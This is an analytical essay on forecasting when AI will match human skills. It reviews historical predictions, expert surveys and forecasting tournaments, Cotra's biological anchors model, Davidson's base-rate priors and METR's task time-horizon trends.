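In an easier version of the test, the interrogator talks to only one player and decides whether it is human. GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of such games in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) and in 54% in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Real people passed about two-thirds of the time in both. So Turing's forecast came true between 2023 and 2025, depending on how strictly one reads his rules. Interrogators might still identify the machines if the games were longer, or if the interrogators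 were experts with money at stake.

The 2025 experiment is only weak evidence about whether machines have human-like minds. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. When they judged a player human because it lacked some knowledge, they tended to be right, so the machines' wide knowledge could still give them away. Jones and Bergen don't think it matters that the models needed a character to play, since a developer could train the same behaviour into them. That is fair if the question is whether machines can pass for people, but a machine that has to hide its wide knowledge to pass has different abilities from the person it imitates.

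### Simon and Newell's predictions

In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a talk Herbert Simon gave in November 1957, the AI pioneers Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, and that one would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also predicted that computers would write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the predictions.

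In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction took 39 years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem is harder to date because mathematicians can disagree about which theorems are important, but on most readings it came decades late. The prediction about psychology failed.

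Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. He thinks people exaggerate how extreme it was. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service work. This makes his forecast about employment more moderate, but his forecast about ability was wrong, since machines could not do all human work by 1980 and still can't in 2026.

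These forecasters were wrong by different factors. Turing's fifty years became about 75, and the ten years for chess became 39. Simon expected machines to do "any work" within twenty years, and 66 have now passed. If the latest AI Impacts forecast for HLMI were wrong by the same factor as the chess forecast, the expected wait of 18 years from the end of 2024 would become about 70, and HLMI would arrive around 2095, just before the end of the century. But the chess forecast did eventually come true, and nobody knows yet what factor applies to "any work", which machines still cannot do.

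Famous predictions are also a biased sample, since people remember the boldest ones. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. In it, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The last group was the largest and now looks right by most definitions, so the field as a whole was a much less misleading guide in 1972 than Simon was.

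### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% chance if a forecaster gave one. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

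Forecasters most often predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. According to Muehlhauser, for example, I. J. Good guessed about 20 years in 1959, 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970.

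One explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass him during his career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition. Good and four other forecasters appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that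 they made the error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, he reports that 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The cluster therefore remains after the correction, but it comes mostly from enthusiasts. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose to work on it.

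The correction removes the evidence that experts know no more than laypeople, but it doesn't show that they know more, because groups can disagree without any of them being accurate. In a cleaned-up version of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Neither date has arrived. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. This is a reason to trust surveys more than public statements, if only because surveys also include people who have no striking prediction to publicize.

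If forecasters would say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, we can learn almost nothing from their answers about when AI will arrive, including whether it will arrive by 2100.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament has produced a clearer record, because participants gave probabilities for specific results. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises its September 2025 scoring of the first questions with known answers. Three of these questions concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

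| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How badly the superforecasters did depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But they clearly weren't independent, since better language models helped with all of them. If they were as closely connected as possible, the chance would be about 1 in 43 (2.3%). The superforecasters may therefore have made one large mistake about language models, which would be much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than four separate mistakes.

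The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year; the true figure was 0.01 million. Two climate technologies are not enough to show that forecasters regularly underestimate software and overestimate heavy equipment, but such a pattern would matter for HLMI, which has to do physical work too.

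The institute has scored only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions so far. Individual forecasters did no better on those than a formula that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also not associated with any particular view about the risks of the coming century. Readers therefore can't use these scores alone to decide which participants to believe about 2100.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found something similar when it reviewed forecasts for 2025 from a survey of 421 people. Their forecasts were much closer to the actual results than those of the tournament's participants. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited its forecasters mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

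| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
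| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The software forecast may have been more accurate than it looks. OpenAI later audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct answers.

Within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's test scores perfectly and still misjudge how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

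Benjamin Todd thinks nearly everyone was too cautious in forecasting recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and researchers did somewhat better. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026.

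The most striking miss was in mathematics. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054, and Todd had estimated a 7% chance that it would do so by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the result, and doing so could take several years. Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

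"Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement, though. Epoch's respondents had already predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, a year earlier than the date for which Todd gave a lower figure. Some of the other misses were on very small tests. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and a new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set contained 15 problems, so the model solved five.

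Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only a little. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18 months. A year's delay is small, but taking 18 months instead of six is a threefold error, not far from Simon and Newell's fourfold error about chess. With the same ratio of error, something forecast to take 20 years would take 60.

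### Test scores and whole jobs

Forecasts about jobs have fared differently from forecasts about tests. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out some procedures. Hinton may well have been more accurate about reading scans than about the need for radiologists.

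Todd's scorecard shows a similar contrast. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts, done for Open Philanthropy, found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on other measures, though less so on economic ones. Revenue is the big exception, since even Epoch's enthusiastic respondents expected only about half of what the companies earned.

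One possible explanation is that businesses are slow to use what machines can already do, in which case the economic record is weak evidence about ability. Another is that the tests leave out much of what makes a job hard, such as working out what a client wants or keeping a project on track for months. Both are probably true to some extent. The second matters more for the claim that machines will match human skills by 2100, because a machine could score full marks on every test in Epoch's table and still be unable to run a school.

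Nobody has a good record of forecasting whole jobs over many decades. A search for systematic evidence about past futurists, published on the blog Cold Takes, mainly found that their records are hard to judge. People who forecast AI should probably give much wider ranges. In *forecasting ai 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

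### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasting is a human skill, and machines seem to have caught up with the best people at some of it. In autumn 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, which puts the same questions to people and machines, and from the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. The best systems are mostly specialised and built by start-ups, but general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

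The lead is recent and open to some dispute. When the forecasting firm Good Judgment published *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters still led overall and were almost 50% more accurate on one type of question. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it was describing a public leaderboard.

This modestly supports the claim that machines will match human skills. Good forecasters weigh incomplete evidence and know when to distrust their own confidence, which is close to what people usually mean by judgement. This also fits Susskind and Susskind's view that machines can often handle uncertainty better than people.

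Astral Codex Ten says the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which may work badly when the trend is unusually fast. Telling an AI system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say the system raises all its estimates without working out what faster progress would lead to.

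The machines also do poorly on "if" questions, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. About a year earlier, the institute had found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome changes.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's questions extend at most ten years ahead, and 2100 is 74 years away. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all information about modern events from an AI system and then having it forecast those events. Researchers could ask a system with no information about events after November 1957 when a computer would become world chess champion, and compare its answer with Simon and Newell's.

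## Forecasting from the brain's computing power, and from base rates

Surveys and tournaments collect people's judgements about when machines will match human skills. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, tried to calculate an answer. Ajeya Cotra started from the computing power of the brain and estimated about an 80% chance that such a machine will be built by 2100. Tom Davidson used the number of years in which people have tried to build one and failed, and a simple version of his method gives about 17%.

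### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning a system that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. It could do so without matching every human skill, since a machine that did all the world's scientific research would transform the economy even if it couldn't do plumbing.

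The model compares two amounts of computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). The first is the amount it would take to train a transformative system, which falls as researchers find better algorithms. The second is the amount the richest buyer could pay for, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The system becomes affordable in the year the second amount overtakes the first.

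Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, so Cotra estimated it from biological anchors. These are biological quantities that might indicate the amount needed, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime.

All but one of the anchors depend on how much computing the human brain does, which Carlsmith (2020) investigated for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He relies most on an estimate based on the brain's mechanism. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each passes a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If imitating one signal takes between one and a hundred FLOP, imitating the whole brain takes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that machines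 can already imitate, such as the retina, and estimated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the physics of computing. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this.

Computers that powerful already existed in 2020. A $10,000 chip could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10¹⁷. But nobody had the software. Developers create modern AI software by training it, which takes vastly more computation than running it, so Cotra needed an anchor for training computation.

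The simplest candidate is a human lifetime. A person takes about a billion (10⁹) seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to an adult at peak ability. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Carlsmith's range for the brain gives a total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough, because babies start with brains already shaped by evolution and machines learn much less from each example than people do. The language model GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Cotra therefore set the median for this hypothesis a thousand times higher, at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Even that seemed suspiciously cheap, because companies could nearly have afforded it in 2020 and would have had strong reasons to try.

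At the other extreme, training a machine might take as much computation as evolution needed to produce us. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and that the typical one was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

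Cotra puts most weight on anchors between these two, which combine the size of the brain with the way neural networks learn. In these, a transformative system runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's figure, to allow for clumsier design. By the proportions of existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The formula for training is

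training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per second the system runs on, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples needed. Cotra takes α to be about 0.8, which gives roughly 10¹³ examples. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. Learning to run a research project might have one of months or years, unless researchers can break the project into short pieces.

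With these round numbers, training takes 10²⁹ × H FLOP. Cotra's full calculation uses ranges instead of single values, and its central estimate is about ten times higher. At that estimate, training takes about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for a horizon of half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ for nine hours, and 3 × 10³⁷ for a year.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Central estimate in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Machines learn about as efficiently as a child, give or take a factor of a thousand | 10²⁷ | 5% |
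| Short horizon | Each training example lasts seconds or minutes | 3 × 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The system has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Slightly above short horizon | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Each example lasts hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Each example lasts months or years | 3 × 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training must repeat the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
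| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how likely each hypothesis is to describe the cheapest route that works, using the algorithms of 2020.

### Reading off the year

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise to about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it leveled off at about 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

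On the medium-horizon estimate, for example, training would have cost about $3 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP on Cotra's figures. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, puts the cost of this sort of training at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. By 2045, ten halvings would have reduced the requirement to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Ten doublings would have raised what a dollar buys to 10²⁰ FLOP, so a budget of $400 billion would buy 4 × 10³¹. No single assumption looks very dramatic, but together they make the training run affordable in the mid-2040s.

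*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the model's inputs with forecasts from the 2022 tournament. It reports that the model's estimated chance of the necessary computation being affordable by 2050 was about 46% across all the anchors. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050. Karnofsky summarises the results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

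The 80% forecast for 2100 depends much less on the economics than the median does. With Cotra's assumptions, about 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP would be affordable in 2100, and better algorithms would have brought the long-horizon requirement down to about 10³⁴. That would be ample for every hypothesis that needs less compute than the evolution anchor, and those hypotheses have a combined weight of 80%. The forecast is therefore close to a restatement of Cotra's probability that some training run needing no more compute than the long-horizon one would work. Cotra could see how someone might put that probability at only one in three, which would bring the forecast for 2100 nearer to one in three as well.

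### What has happened since 2020

The 2050 date now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the model's assumptions with actual growth, using figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate gives a 140,000-fold increase.

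Cotra forecast spending and chip prices quite well but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, and then assumed a slower rate because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program had become an easy task. Cotra acknowledged having researched algorithms the least of the model's four main parts.

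Davidson's 2023 successor to the model includes AI speeding up its own development. When Crox put the newer growth figures into it, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a partial vindication, because fixing one or two inputs makes the date match what people in the field now expect. But agreement with current opinion is a weak test, since the same growth has influenced that opinion and 2030 is still in the future.

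Cotra also revised the forecast in 2022, to a median of roughly 2040, with 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The change came partly from evidence, including the discovery that chips in 2020 had been nearly ten times better value than the model assumed, and partly from a lower target. Cotra had been picturing a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but came to think that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could develop the rest. That's a reasonable view about what would transform the world, but it means that the 2020 and 2022 dates refer to somewhat different systems.

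Training runs have passed the lifetime anchor. The largest run of 2025 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times the 10²⁴ that a brain performs while growing up. None of these runs has produced a transformative system, which would have visibly raised the growth rate of the world economy. So a machine doesn't automatically match an adult just because its training used as much computation as a brain performs by adulthood.

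Cotra never claimed that it would. The lifetime hypothesis had a median of 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a long tail above that. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020, which is a hundred times the median but still within the tail. The hypothesis now looks unlikely, but it isn't ruled out. The short-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP is a few hundred times higher again, and the hypotheses with most of the weight require even more, so the absence of transformative AI in 2026 is little evidence against them.

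These training runs don't contradict Carlsmith's estimate either. His figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is the computing power needed to run a system as capable as the brain, given the right software, and he made no claim about how hard that software would be to find. If the true figure is 10¹⁷, a brain's computation over a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs have only just passed. If it's 10²¹, the largest runs are still thousands of times too small.

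### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has warned for decades that it could destroy humanity, argued in 2021 that forecasting AI from the brain's computing power was hopeless. He thought brains and machines use computation so differently that you can't infer how much one will need from how much the other uses. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

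He also thought the record of such estimates counted strongly against them. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate showing that AGI is 30 years away, which was Cotra's median estimate.

The usual reply is that the brain can help us estimate how much computing a machine would need to match its thinking, even if the machine thinks differently. Similarly, horsepower compares an engine's output with that of horses, though the engine works differently. Carlsmith says his estimates don't require the brain to perform anything like FLOP, or to share any design with a computer.

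But horsepower measures an engine's output, while FLOP measure an input, like the oats a horse eats. A steam engine that burned exactly as much energy as a horse ate would have pulled far less, because early engines wasted nearly all their fuel. To work out how much coal an engine needs to match a horse, you need to know their relative efficiency, and Yudkowsky's objection amounts to saying that nobody knows the relative efficiency of brains and software.

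Cotra offers some evidence for a link between the brain's computing power and the computing power AI will need. A brief comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts found that the machines tend to need ten to a thousand times more energy to run, and a thousand to 100,000 times more to make. Another approach is to compare AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing, for example by asking whether AlphaStar seems roughly as sophisticated as a bee. This evidence is enough to dispute "no information", but far too thin to fix a date to within a decade.

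The anchors are more defensible when used to set limits. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for this purpose. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who know what they're looking for ought to succeed with no more computation than it used, and probably with much less. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than all the animals on Earth use in a second, yet it produced a system considerably better at strategy than a worm.

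Even the upper limit could be too low. Cotra's 10⁴¹ counts the computation in nervous systems but leaves out the bodies, weather and predators that tested them, and engineers might have to simulate some of that. Evolution may also have been lucky to produce intelligence. Our existence doesn't rule that out, because intelligent creatures will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" has to cover both possibilities and any that nobody has thought of. Cotra's report allows that 25% would be defensible, and that seems closer to right.

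Yudkowsky expected transformative AI before 2050 because he thought researchers would either succeed quickly with existing methods or discover better ones in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten judges that existing methods are succeeding quickly and that the sort of paradigm shift he seemed to have in mind hasn't come. His reasoning for an early date therefore looks good, but his claim that computation was the wrong thing to measure looks weaker than it did in 2021.

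### What the comparison implies about human-like minds

If computing power serves only as a benchmark, Cotra's forecast supports the claim that machines will match human skills but provides almost no evidence about whether they will have human-like minds. The same number of FLOP could run a close imitation of human reasoning or something no person would recognise. Carlsmith notes that the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient, which is one reason his figures are estimates of how much computation would be enough, not how much is necessary.

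The gap between the anchors is some evidence about how machines learn. If the lifetime anchor had worked without adjustment, machines would be learning about as much from each hour of experience as children do, and one might suspect that they were learning in a similar way. But GPT-3 took in a hundred lifetimes of reading, which suggests that it learns differently from children.

Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have shaped a newborn's brain, while a neural network starts from random numbers. Training might therefore correspond to evolution and childhood together, in which case a hundred lifetimes is very few. The comparison suggests that the machine acquires its abilities differently from a child, but it can't show whether the finished system reasons differently from an adult.

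The model is more informative about an AI's likely mix of abilities. Cotra's estimates describe a balanced system, about as good as a person across the board, because that is the natural comparison for a brain. Developers have no reason to wait for one. It will probably be cheaper to build a system that far surpasses people at some things and is hopeless at others, and such a system could transform the economy first. So although the forecast is anchored on the human brain, it gives reason to expect that the first transformative machine will have a very unhuman pattern of strengths. The anchors imply nothing about conscious experience, unless one already believes that enough computation of any kind produces it.

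### Davidson's base rates

Davidson's 2021 *Report on Semi-informative Priors* estimates how likely AGI is, given only that people have been trying to build it without success since 1956, when a workshop gave AI research its name. It uses a version of a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events that have never happened. Each year counts as one trial, and each failure makes success in the next trial a little less likely.

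The rule needs a starting value, the chance of success in the very first year. Davidson considered how often scientific fields achieve hugely ambitious goals, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open, and favoured a value of about 1 in 300. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is then

1 / (300 + n)

By 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance of success in the following year is 1/370 and the chance of failure is 369/370. The year after that, the chance of failure is 370/371, and so on until 442/443 for 2100. Multiplying all 74 fractions gives the chance that nobody succeeds by 2100. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 369/443, or about 83%. The chance of AGI by 2100 is 1 − 369/443, or about 17%.

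This is much lower than the other forecasts because the rule leaves out nearly all the differences between 1966 and 2026. If AI research had made almost no progress since 1956, the answer would still be 17%. The surveyed researchers took existing AI systems into account, and Cotra's model depends on how fast computing grows. Davidson deliberately left such evidence out so that people could see what they ought to believe before adding it.

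The starting value matters a great deal.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2100, if it hasn't arrived by 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 50 | 38% |
| 1 in 2 | 51% |

Even the absurdly hopeful starting value of 1 in 2, from Laplace's original rule, gives only 51%, because 70 years of failure greatly reduce such a high starting value. The forecast can go much higher only if we count fewer failures. Someone who thinks serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, would count only 14. That raises the forecast to 83% with a starting value of 1 in 2, but only to 19% with 1 in 300.

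A base-rate forecast can also count researchers' labour or computation instead of years. A year in which developers train systems with several times more computation than ever before seems a better test of whether AGI is possible than a quiet year in the 1970s. Davidson combined versions that count years, labour and computation, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Counting computation can change the answer drastically. Suppose someone in 2020 gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and spread that chance evenly over the 17 tenfold increases in that range. Training runs have since covered nearly three of the 17 without producing AGI. If they reach 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP by 2100, as Cotra's assumptions allow, the chance of AGI by then is about 48%. If better algorithms have the same effect as another 100,000-fold increase in computation, it's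 about 75%. But the two ends of the range are the lifetime and evolution anchors, so once the base-rate method counts computation, its conclusion depends on the biological anchors and can't serve as an independent check on them.

The version that counts years is independent, and it shows how strong the evidence from recent progress must be to support a much higher forecast. Moving from 17% to the LEAP panel's 80% requires evidence that is about 20 times more likely in a world where AGI arrives this century than in one where it doesn't. AI that solves open problems in mathematics and forecasts elections as well as the best people is surely more likely in the first kind of world. It is harder to say whether it is 20 times more likely, because a technology that stalled just short of doing whole jobs would probably have done most of these things before it stalled.

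## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Another method measures how fast AI systems' abilities have grown and extrapolates the trend. It depends more on what AI can already do than Cotra's anchors or Davidson's base rates do. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months.

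### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.

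METR then runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred such tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

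The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those figures imply that b is about 0.4. On that curve, the model would complete about 30% of 20-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates.

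A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. At that length, a model's odds of success are even on average but vary from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So the time a person needs partly explains how hard a task is for a model, but not fully. This is only weak evidence that models' strengths differ from ours, because a single programmer would also find some two-hour tasks easy and others impossible.

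| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures down to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected an error, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

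From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months for models from 2019 to early 2025. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, doubling every four months multiplies it by eight, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

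The drop from 109 days to 89 came from changing the tasks, not the models. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Because the estimate depends this much on the choice of tasks, it is not a precise measure of AI progress.

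The faster growth since 2024 may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, links it to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success), which has taken a growing share of developers' computation. That share can't grow indefinitely, so the commentary predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

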